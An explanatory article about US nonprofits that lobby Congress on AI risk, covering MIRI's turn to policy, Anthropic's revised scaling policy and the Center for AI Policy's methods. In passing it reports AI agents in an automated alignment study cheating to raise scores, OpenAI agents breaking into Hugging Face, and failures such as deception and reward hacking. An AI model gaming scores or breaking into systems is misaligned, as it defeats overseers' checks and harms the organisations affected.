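# Policy-focused AI safety organisations in the United States: from technical research to advocacy on national security risks

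## What are policy-focused AI safety organisations?

Policy-focused AI safety organisations are nonprofit groups that try to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence by changing what governments do. In the United States they brief members of Congress and their staff, draft and endorse bills, testify at hearings, press federal agencies to act, and organise voters to contact their representatives. These dangers range from AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. Some of the people who do this work were previously technical AI safety researchers, and many others came from politics, philanthropy or business.

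A filing by the AI Policy Network, a small lobbying group, gives an idea of the daily work. Its chief operating officer, Jeffrey Starr, signed the *Lobbying Report* (2026), a quarterly form that US law requires of organisations with paid lobbyists, on 15 July 2026. It lists seven lobbyists: two former members of the House of Representatives and five former congressional aides, some to Republicans and some to Democrats. Their subjects included "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence", superintelligence being an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They also included the yearly defence bill, money for the federal office that tests AI models, protection for whistleblowers in AI companies, and eight bills on the export of chips and related technology. The form names the bills the lobbyists raised, but not what they asked for or whether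 anyone in Congress changed their mind.

This work differs from alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Much alignment research takes place inside labs, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train frontier models. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. An alignment researcher might test whether a frontier model deceives its evaluators, while an advocate might ask Congress to require such a test before the lab releases the model.

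### Advocacy and lobbying

Advocacy means arguing for a policy and trying to persuade decision-makers to support it. Lobbying is the part of advocacy that seeks to influence specific legislation, and US law defines and limits it. An advocate who explains to a senator's aide how humans could lose control of AI is lobbying only if she also asks for the senator's vote on a particular bill. The distinction matters for a nonprofit's legal form. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code, can receive tax-deductible donations but may lobby only within limits, while a 501(c)(4) may lobby freely but its donors get no deduction.

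In direct advocacy, the organisation's own people meet officials, often in private. In a 2025 funding appeal, *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, Starr reported more than two dozen closed events with key members of Congress over the previous year, split about evenly between the parties. These were typically dinners, and each event lasted between one and three hours. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks.) Organisations also testify at public hearings. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 18 March 2026 at a hearing on Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. He asked whether Congress would repeat with AI the mistakes it had made with that law (Carson, 2026, *Testimony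 of Brad R. Carson*).

In grassroots advocacy, an organisation persuades constituents, the voters in a lawmaker's district or state, to write to, call or visit that lawmaker. PauseAI US relies on it heavily. The group has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, trains volunteers to meet their representatives, and reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and over 5,000 calls and emails so far. It has counted calls through a web form that callers fill in afterwards, so the true number could well be higher. The same person often does both grassroots advocacy and direct lobbying. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, Elmore described an organising director based in Washington who lobbies congressional offices and also runs letter-writing workshops for the public. Federal disclosure law is based on contacts between paid lobbyists and officials, so phone calls from voters need not appear in any lobbying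 report.

Nearly all these groups call themselves nonpartisan or bipartisan. A nonpartisan group is not tied to a political party, but it can take positions on policy. The Center for AI Policy, for example, described itself as nonpartisan and gave its mission as "require safe AI". Nonpartisan groups can also have staff with strong party histories. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, helped build the Tea Party movement and managed a Senate campaign for John Cornyn, a Texas Republican. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira before the 2026 midterm elections, he said the AI safety movement was bipartisan, though he works largely to win over conservatives and religious leaders.

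### The parts of government they try to move

Each of the 535 members of Congress has an office, where advocates mostly meet aides. An aide who covers technology usually covers several other subjects too. Bills go first to a committee, a group of members in charge of one field, and most go no further because the chair never schedules a vote. Which committee an advocate needs to reach therefore depends on the proposal. The Armed Services committees handle military AI, and the Senate Commerce Committee handles much of technology policy. House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking handle export controls, while the Appropriations committees divide up the money.

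A bill that leaves committee still has to pass both chambers. The Senate is the harder one, because ending debate there on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes. Neither party has held 60 seats since 2010, so a bill that only one party supports will normally fail. AI safety groups therefore need supporters in both parties for practical reasons as much as on principle. The president can then veto a bill that Congress has passed, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

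Few bills clear all of this on their own, which makes the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) attractive. Congress has passed this defence bill every year since the early 1960s, and neither party wants to be blamed for delaying it. Members attach measures to it that might never get a separate vote. Encode, an advocacy group with staff in Washington, California and Massachusetts, claims credit for one such provision in the NDAA for fiscal year 2025. The provision commits the United States to keeping AI from weakening the safeguards on its nuclear weapons, and to launching a nuclear weapon only if the president takes an active step to order it. The AI Policy Network's July report lists both the House and the Senate versions of the next defence bill. The two chambers write their versions separately and then negotiate a common text, so a measure included in one version may be dropped from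 the final bill.

The NDAA sets policy and authorises programmes, but the money comes through separate appropriations bills. Those bills matter for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. CAISI's work with the labs rests largely on voluntary agreements. It was created by administrative action, so an administration could reshape or close it without a vote in Congress. In 2026, the AI Policy Network's lobbyists therefore sought to secure funding for CAISI and to "codify" it, or establish it in statute.

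Policy organisations also make smaller requests through appropriations bills. Encode reports that it secured language in the committee report on a Senate defence spending bill for fiscal year 2026, directing DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to prioritise work on AI reliability, hardware security and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs). Such language is generally not legally binding, but agencies tend to follow it because the same committee writes next year's budget.

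The advocates are also interested in a second Commerce Department power, which is stronger than testing. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips companies may sell abroad, to whom, and under what licence. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of these chips, so whoever controls their export has some influence over who can build such models. The bureau can tighten or loosen its rules without new legislation, while Congress can write limits into law or give the bureau more staff and better tools. The Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported chips, appears in both the AI Policy Network's report and The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed in January by the Alliance's lobbying arm. Both reports name only the House and the Senate as the bodies contacted, so at least in those quarters,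 the two groups were pursuing changes to export policy through Congress rather than the bureau.

Some organisations also work on state policy. Encode says it helped pass laws on frontier AI companies in California, New York and Illinois, and it runs a coalition against federal preemption, in which a federal rule would override state laws on the same matter.

### Ten organisations and their founders

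The organisations agree that advanced AI is dangerous but propose very different remedies. After many years of working on the alignment problem, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley concluded that AI development should stop altogether until someone solves it. When the Center for AI Policy introduced itself, it proposed a federal authority that would license advanced systems, monitor hardware and hold emergency powers to shut down frontier development. *Vision into Action*, Future of Life Institute's recommendations to the Senate, would require developers to show that their most advanced systems are fit for release.

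Other groups stay much closer to the existing aims of US policy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* include federal investment in American chipmaking and faster permits for chip manufacturers, along with stricter export enforcement. Chip companies could support much of that list, whereas MIRI's position would put their best customers out of business. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* sets out a broader programme that covers both present harms and emerging risks and includes keeping America's lead among its principles.

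Blank cells in the table mark unconfirmed facts, and a few entries rely on outside references. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, dates the Center for AI Policy to June 2023. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* dates that institute to March 2014, and InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* gives its tax status. The date for PauseAI US is the date it registered in California, as listed by PauseAI, the wider movement it belongs to.

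| Organisation | Founded | Legal form | Main demand | Where the founders came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | 501(c)(3) | A halt to AI development until researchers solve alignment | Technical research |
| Center for AI Policy | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | Federal licensing of advanced AI, with emergency powers | Technical research (at least one co-founder) |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | | 501(c)(4) | Chip security and protection against national security threats | |
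| AI Policy Network | | 501(c)(4) | Preparation for AGI, including data-centre security and transparency rules | Business |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2023 | 501(c)(4) | A governance framework that protects the public and still allows innovation | Politics and business |
| Encode | | | Transparency and outside audits for frontier AI companies | |
| Secure AI Project | | | Laws to reduce severe harm from advanced AI | Philosophy and grant-making |
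| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | 501(c)(3) | Audits and licences for the most advanced systems | Scientific and technical research, business |
| PauseAI US | 2024 | 501(c)(3) | An international treaty to pause frontier AI development | Biology |
| Alliance for Secure AI | | | Safeguards on AI, leading to regulation of superintelligence | Politics (its chief executive) |

Only three of the ten organisations have a confirmed founder from technical AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky set up MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but turned to aligning it within about three years. Thomas Larsen, a co-founder of the Center for AI Policy, had done safety research at MIRI. The Future of Life Institute's founders included Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind research scientist, as well as the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Center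 for AI Safety Action Fund may well be a fourth, since its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety, is a research nonprofit led by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks.

The others came from different backgrounds. Carson and Gastfriend (2024), in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*, introduced themselves as a former member of Congress and the founder of a health technology start-up. Daniel Colson co-founded a financial technology company before he founded the AI Policy Network, according to the AI Policy Institute, the polling and research group he also runs. Nick Beckstead of the Secure AI Project trained as a philosopher. According to his *About Me* (2025), he worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where the work he funded included machine learning research for AI safety.

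Founders are an imperfect guide to who does the work, however. In 2025 Larsen was guiding the AI Policy Network's legislative strategy. He worked under an executive director from business and alongside the head of government affairs, Mark Beall, who had been the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Counting only founders would show that organisation as having no researchers.

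## Why do some alignment researchers leave technical work for policy?

Larsen and the staff of MIRI are among the minority of AI safety advocates who worked on alignment before turning to policy. People who make this move usually give some mix of four reasons. They doubt that anyone will solve alignment before AI systems become dangerous. They think safety techniques do little good while labs are free to ignore them. They believe that advocacy has far fewer people than research, so one more person makes more difference there. And they think officials need advisers who understand the technology. A person can hold some of these reasons without the others. For example, someone who expects alignment research to succeed may still want a law that makes labs use the results.

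### Running out of time to solve alignment

MIRI is the best-known case of an organisation giving up on solving alignment in time, which it did after nearly two decades of trying. From about 2006 to 2012 its staff mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In 2013 they turned to "agent foundations", mathematical research on how an idealised agent would reason and make decisions. In 2017 they moved their main effort to a programme that involved more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that this push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

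MIRI spent the next two years regrouping, and its researchers explained their pessimism at length. They thought humanity understood far too little about how to align a smarter-than-human system, and that most alignment researchers weren't working on the central problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then turned out to be more capable than some of them had expected. In autumn 2023, a poll of most MIRI researchers found a median estimate of nine years until AGI and a mean of 14.6 years.

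MIRI moved into policy because its leaders became more hopeful about governments as well as pessimistic about research. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. According to Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, it was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing. That December Malo Bourgon, who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, was among sixteen guests at a bipartisan Senate forum on AI risk. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

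MIRI's strategy update of January 2024 set three objectives:

- **Policy:** make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can secure it.
- **Communications:** explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the policy objective.
- **Research:** keep some alignment work going, with less hope that it would bear fruit in time, and add research that helps the other two objectives.

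In the update, Bourgon expected policy and communications to take priority over research. He wrote that such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. If governments would not agree to a halt, he wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

To support its policy work, MIRI set up a Technical Governance Team, initially with two researchers, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett. Stewart described its tasks as finding the limits of labs' voluntary safety policies, designing alternatives, answering consultations from standards bodies and governments, and advising policymakers. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in November the team published a draft international agreement to halt the advance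 towards superintelligence. A commenter on *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser* wrote that donations used to produce alignment papers and have more recently produced governance research and the book.

MIRI kept up the same mix in 2026. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the governance team published six papers for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Soares spoke at a CNBC summit for chief executives, and Bourgon appeared on Fox News. MIRI also started AI StopWatch, an AI news and analysis channel (MIRI, 2026). In October it updated a memo that collects Chinese statements in favour of international AI governance, and it offered 1,000 free electronic copies of the book. Direct work in Washington is a smaller part of the mix. In 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team told a forum user, Roko, who had asked what MIRI was doing, that it did some work in the capital,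 within the limits of its 501(c)(3) status.

MIRI's argument for moving to policy draws on the failure of its own technical programmes, which is strong evidence about those programmes and weaker evidence about everyone else's. Still, people who stayed in technical work share much of MIRI's pessimism. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

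A researcher who leaves technical work also needs a reason to think that policy can provide more time, and this is the weakest part of the argument. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin is hopeful about the Congress elected in November 2026 and thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House, which he considers hard to reach without weakening the bill until it is not especially useful. The worldwide halt that MIRI wants would also need the cooperation of other governments.

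### Has alignment research sped up?

An obvious objection to MIRI's pessimism is that technical work now moves faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this work with little human guidance. Chen did the research as an Anthropic fellow, and Kirchner works for the company.

They picked ten failures that existing tests can measure:

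- sycophancy, or giving up a true answer because the user disagrees
- complying with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
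- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, the researchers chose a small, openly available model to repair. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the repair in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the other agents' results and a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the result.

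The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers took the geometric mean of three to five tests, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement, so an agent could not win by doing very well on a single test. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions did not count.

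On all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed ideas for seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents found a method that beat the humans' ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

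The study has other limits, most of which Chen and colleagues list. The tests only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and nobody checked whether the repairs survive extensive further training. Of 1,601 attempts, 39 involved cheating, mostly an agent resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Most importantly for MIRI's argument, the agents need a test to aim at, and no test exists for a failure that nobody has seen yet. Anthropic's blog presents the study under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the "well-characterized" in the paper's own title is closer to what the study showed.

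Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that, beyond such tests, alignment research includes many tasks whose results people find hard to check. Automated research on these tasks could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither the humans nor the agents notice. The developer would then train the next, more capable model, wrongly believing it was safe. This could happen even if no AI system tried to sabotage the work.

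The study is good news about known faults in current models, but I don't think it is much evidence about superintelligence. Hubinger made his remark about having no plan a month after the study appeared. The study also found that agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. If that holds up, someone who works on well-measured failures gives up less by moving to policy than they would have a few years ago. People who can invent tests for failures that don't have one would be a greater loss to research.

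### Techniques that labs are free to ignore

A safety technique helps only if the companies that train frontier models use it, which may be expensive or slow them down. Advocates who make this argument can point to Anthropic, which presents itself as one of the more safety-focused labs.

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under its if-then commitments, Anthropic would have to adopt stricter safeguards if, for example, a model became able to help people make biological weapons. If its safeguards fell behind, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

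Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards. It also said that government action had "moved slowly" and that safety had yet to gain real traction at the federal level.

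Anthropic has kept part of its old commitment. It still promises to delay a highly capable model for as long as it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither promise applies in the more likely situation, a close race in which some rivals are careless.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published with the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. The first version of the policy reserved this for an extreme emergency, and the second broadened it. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they still thought the change in v3.0 made it more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. On balance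 they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also welcomed the new public reports on risk, though Anthropic will mostly be assessing itself.

Advocates see this as close to an admission that voluntary commitments give way under competition. Anthropic's board can change the policy without outside approval, and the company put three further versions into effect by the end of May. In the policy, Anthropic concludes that having third parties oversee all relevant developers is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the whole industry.

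Even so, labs do put some safety research into practice. Anthropic has kept the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that it introduced in May 2025, including filters on its models' inputs and outputs. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own first framework. Labs seem willing to adopt less burdensome measures but hesitant about those that would let a rival get ahead, such as a pause or security against foreign intelligence services. Binding rules matter most for the second kind. A researcher can also work on adoption from inside a lab. One member of MIRI's staff dissented from the 2024 strategy partly because they expected more from persuading decision-makers in labs than from regulation in the next one to three years.

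### An illustration with two factors

The arguments about time and adoption fit into a simple model. The numbers are invented, and the model treats the two chances as independent:

chance of success = chance that researchers find a technique in time × chance that labs adopt it

Suppose a pessimist puts the first chance at 0.2, an optimist puts it at 0.8, and both put the chance of adoption at 0.5. The table shows the effect of raising either chance by five percentage points.

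| | Starting point | Five points more on finding a technique | Five points more on adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 | 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11 |
| Optimist | 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.85 × 0.50 = 0.425 | 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44 |

The chance of success is the chance that researchers find an alignment technique in time multiplied by the chance that developers adopt it, so raising the lower of the two by a given amount helps more. Researchers who are pessimistic about finding a technique therefore have more reason to seek a delay to frontier development, which would give them longer to look, while optimists have more reason to seek binding standards. Someone as pessimistic as MIRI might put the chance of finding a technique in time at 0.02. A law that raised the chance of adoption from 0.5 to 1 would then raise the chance of success only from 0.01 to 0.02,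 which helps to explain why MIRI asks for a halt rather than safety standards.

This doesn't prove that pessimists should leave research, because research raises the first factor too. To justify leaving, they also have to believe that a year of advocacy would help more than a year in the laboratory. The factors also affect each other. A technique that takes half an hour of training is easier to adopt than one that makes a model slower or less capable, and a law that requires proof of safety gives labs a reason to pay for the research.

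### Too few advocates and too few advisers

One argument for moving to policy is that if hundreds of people already work on a research problem and only a handful brief Congress on it, a newcomer may achieve more by briefing Congress. The AI Policy Network, for instance, has seven lobbyists to cover all of Congress.

Technical alignment research is short of people too. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. Automation may ease that shortage for problems with clear tests. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. But automation would do little for the open-ended work that worries Bowkis and colleagues. More advocates, meanwhile, help only if officials will meet them. In an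 account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, Soares told the magazine Intelligencer that he used to fight for lawmakers' attention. By autumn 2026, a meeting he had planned with one representative drew about six, who asked basic questions such as how much time was left.

Questions like these are also a reason to have technical advisers. An aide who covers several subjects can't easily judge whether a proposed test would detect a deceptive model, or whether a lab is right to call a safeguard impossible. Labs are willing to send experts to explain, but those experts' employers have a stake in the answer. Witnesses at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026 included the head of Anthropic's team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and staff from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Former researchers Alex Turner (Google DeepMind) and Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI) also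 testified remotely, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

However, officials can get independent advice without anyone changing career. When a Senate subcommittee held a hearing that autumn on attacks by AI agents, its witnesses included Chris Painter, president of METR, and Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research. Both men still run their organisations, which evaluate frontier models. A viewer whose account Mowshowitz reprinted thought most of the senators already clearly understood terms such as misalignment. The need for technical advice is a good reason for researchers to make time for officials, but it becomes a reason to leave research only when the work is continuous, such as helping to draft a bill and then defending its wording for months.

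### Larsen, Hendrycks and Coxon

Thomas Larsen moved fully into policy work. He knew the field he was leaving, having written a guide in 2022 with the forecaster Eli Lifland to what the various technical alignment groups were doing and why. In 2023 he co-founded the Center for AI Policy, whose mission of requiring safe AI follows from the argument about adoption. He later joined the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs, and co-wrote *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. This was forecasting rather than lobbying, but it overlapped with his work for the AI Policy Network.

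Dan Hendrycks took up policy work while continuing his research. He led the development of MMLU, a widely used test of models' general knowledge. In 2023 his Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal ...". The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund does the lobbying. A researcher who runs his own organisation can divide the work this way much more easily than a junior employee of a lab.

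Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, but he worked on pretraining rather than alignment, and as of October the press had not reported him taking a policy job. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it more open about safety. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote on X, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives".

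Jacob Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to win the race themselves. He had considered moving to a safety role there, but said, "Even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared what the pressure would do later.

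One critic quoted in The Indian Express's *‘Gambling with our lives’* complained that the former Anthropic employee had drawn enormous attention and offered no solution. That is a little unfair, since he had suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities and, in New York, asked for a slowdown in frontier development, though he left the details to others. His resignation reached Congress within days, and The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill.

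### Are researchers the right people for this?

When MIRI announced its new strategy, some readers doubted that staff hired for their technical ability could succeed in politics. Even a sympathetic reader found the tone of Yudkowsky's TIME article unprofessional. Organisations usually respond to such concerns by hiring people with the missing skills. MIRI recruited a communications team, and Larsen worked with people from politics and government at the AI Policy Network.

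There is some evidence that MIRI's people can persuade politicians. Mowshowitz reports that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* convinced Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, that AI threatens human survival. The sudden demand for meetings is harder to attribute to anyone's skill, because it followed Coxon's resignation and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MIRI had partly planned for this. In its 2024 update, it argued that even if policymakers were unreceptive at first, early groundwork could prove useful after a serious AI accident alarmed them.

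A harsher critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would put people off technical research. The prediction about influence now looks too pessimistic, at least on access. It is hard to check whether MIRI has put people off, because there is no record of people who never enter a field. MIRI's defenders can say that it had begun winding down its alignment work in late 2020, before it had a new strategy, so the move to policy took little research away. But newcomers may still be discouraged if they hear from one of the field's oldest organisations that their work will probably come too late.

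How much alignment research is lost when someone leaves also depends on what that person worked on. Larsen was an alignment researcher, and according to Wen and colleagues, the field already had too few of them. Coxon's resignation did not reduce their number, because his job had been to make the models more capable.

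## How do advocates work on Congress, and what did the Center for AI Policy achieve?

The Center for AI Policy, which Thomas Larsen co-founded, started work in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. By January 2025 it had ten staff, including former aides to a Republican and a Democratic member of Congress. It ran out of money and closed later that year. Lobbying groups rarely describe in public how they work, but the Center's staff did so at length, first to raise money and then to explain what had gone wrong.

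Jason Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy's executive director and a former product safety litigator, thought only Congress could both overrule the largest AI companies and make a decision that would last. A new president can cancel an executive order, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, and federal law can override state law. Congress doesn't pass many laws, but it very rarely repeals them.

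### Winning a staffer's attention

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of seven posts, Green-Lowe argued that policy ideas have almost no chance unless advocates actively promote them. One reason is that congressional aides have so little time. He imagined an overworked aide who puts in 3,000 hours a year and covers six fields of policy. Each field has 20 topics, of which AI is one, and each topic has 25 competing proposals:

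3,000 hours ÷ 6 fields ÷ 20 topics ÷ 25 proposals = 1 hour per proposal

Interruptions would cut that hour to 20 or 30 minutes a year. On these numbers, AI as a whole would get 25 hours, though people who repeat the estimate sometimes present it as an aide's total time for AI. The inputs are guesses, and an aide to a committee that handles technology would spend far longer. Still, most aides won't read a 40-page paper on a single proposal.

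An advocate therefore has to make the first meeting easy to accept. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Wasil (2023) described holding 50 to 70 meetings with staffers in May and June 2023. He worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had approved the trip but hadn't asked him to make it. He sent a short email to aides who covered technology and was impressed by how many replied. ChatGPT was six months old, and he doubted he could have got so many meetings on any other subject.

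The Center for AI Policy asked for half-hour meetings too, but it also sought out aides who would never have replied to an email about catastrophic risk. It held panels on AI and music or AI and education, where speakers could mention the larger dangers in passing, and ran happy hours for aides and researchers. In February 2025 it brought research groups from 14 universities to a House office building to demonstrate the risks of the latest AI systems, according to its *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*. MIT students showed automated phone attacks and an AI system's capacity for strategic deception, as MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI* confirms. Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois, toured the exhibits for half an hour.

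Many ideas get no further than the first meeting because they sound like science fiction. Advocates disagree about how to prevent this. Wasil mentioned loss of control only as one item in a longer list of threats, though he later thought advocates should put more emphasis on sudden jumps in AI capabilities. The Center for AI Policy promised at its launch to be explicit with policymakers about extinction, but it was careful about which remedy it proposed. In Green-Lowe's experience, policymakers met talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research with blank stares and soon ended the meeting, but talk of mandatory audits got advocates invited back. PauseAI US does ask for a pause, however, and still gets meetings with lawmakers.

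### From a memo to a sponsor

After the conversation, the aide needs something short to keep and pass on. Wasil began carrying a one-page summary halfway through his trip and wished he had done so from the start. The page has to contain a request. A commenter on his account, who had been trying to do AI policy work in Washington since 2018, warned that aides get annoyed when visitors describe an unfamiliar problem and expect them to find the solution.

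Many of the people Wasil met even asked whether he had draft legislation. Writing a bill forces advocates to settle questions that a research paper can leave open, such as which department would run a new safety office. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which isn't a regulator, told the Center for AI Policy that the agency had no interest in enforcing AI rules, so the Center concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office. Senator Mitt Romney proposed such an office in December 2024. A draft doesn't have to be perfect, because lawyers employed by Congress make the final edits. But an idea can fail at this stage if no agency wants it or nobody can say who would pay for it.

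Some readers of Wasil's account thought that AI safety groups had been slow to talk to Congress because they had little to ask for and needed years of research first. One knew of somebody who had been gaining influence in government but left because the field had no requests to make. Wasil replied that most published proposals were still lists of broad ideas, such as "licensing", and were not close to the text of a bill. Both could be right, since a field may need research to find its ideas and then neglect to turn them into bills.

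Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so the advocate next needs a sponsor. Members don't want to work on a bill that is bound to fail, and their aides will ask who supports it and who will fight it. According to Green-Lowe, one of the most common questions in the Center's meetings was what some other group thought of its policy. The Center employed one organiser to recruit members of the public and another to talk to trade associations, companies and academics. Congressional offices had asked pointed questions about whom the Center represented, and it lost credibility when nobody on its staff had the job of finding out. A member who likes an idea may still decline to sponsor it, because a fight with a large technology company would use up influence the member wants for something else.

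### From a sponsor to a law

Once a member has introduced a bill, other members can cosponsor it and outside groups can endorse it. Endorsements matter most for bills that few people have heard of. In 2024 the Center was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. The worry was that terrorists could use AI to design a biological weapon and order the parts by post. Green-Lowe believed Congress took the lack of other endorsements as a sign that experts didn't consider the risk important. Former staff also cite research in which bills with more endorsements attracted more cosponsors. That doesn't prove that the endorsements helped, because a popular bill tends to attract both.

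In committee, advocates can suggest changes to a bill's wording, offer witnesses and answer questions from the committee's lawyers. A bill can still fail after the committee approves it. The Senate Commerce Committee approved several bipartisan AI bills in 2024, but some went no further, and a bill that hasn't passed lapses when the two-year Congress ends. In 2025 the Center was trying to persuade members to reintroduce some of them.

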